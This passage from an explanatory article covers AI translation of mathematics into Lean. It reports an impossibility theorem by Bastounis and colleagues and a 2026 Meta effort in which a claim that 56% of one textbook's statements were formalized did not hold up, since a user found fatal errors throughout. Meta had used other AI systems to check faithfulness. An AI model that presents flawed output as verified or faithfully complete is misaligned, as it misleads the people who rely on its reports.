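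Bastounis and colleagues prove that when $k$ is at least 9, no algorithm can decide for every polynomial whether $N$ exists, even with a perfect solution to Turing's halting problem. No AI can therefore always either translate faithfully or correctly report that no faithful translation is possible, because it would have to decide whether $N$ exists.

Like Turing's theorem, this one is about handling every case. A translator could decline to answer when it isn't sure. It could also state the hidden assumption, as "if $N$ exists, then…", and leave someone else to prove that $N$ exists. This would change the wording, but for many purposes the result would be more useful than a literal translation.

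The practical evidence is more worrying than the theorem. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated material from 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who soon found serious errors. Meta claimed that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalized, but a user who examined them couldn't find one without a fatal error. Meta had used other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful.

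Lean can't check whether an explanation matches the proof it accepted. A mismatch matters little to someone who only needs a working program, but a reader who wants to learn from the explanation needs a person, or a much more reliable translator, to confirm that the two match.
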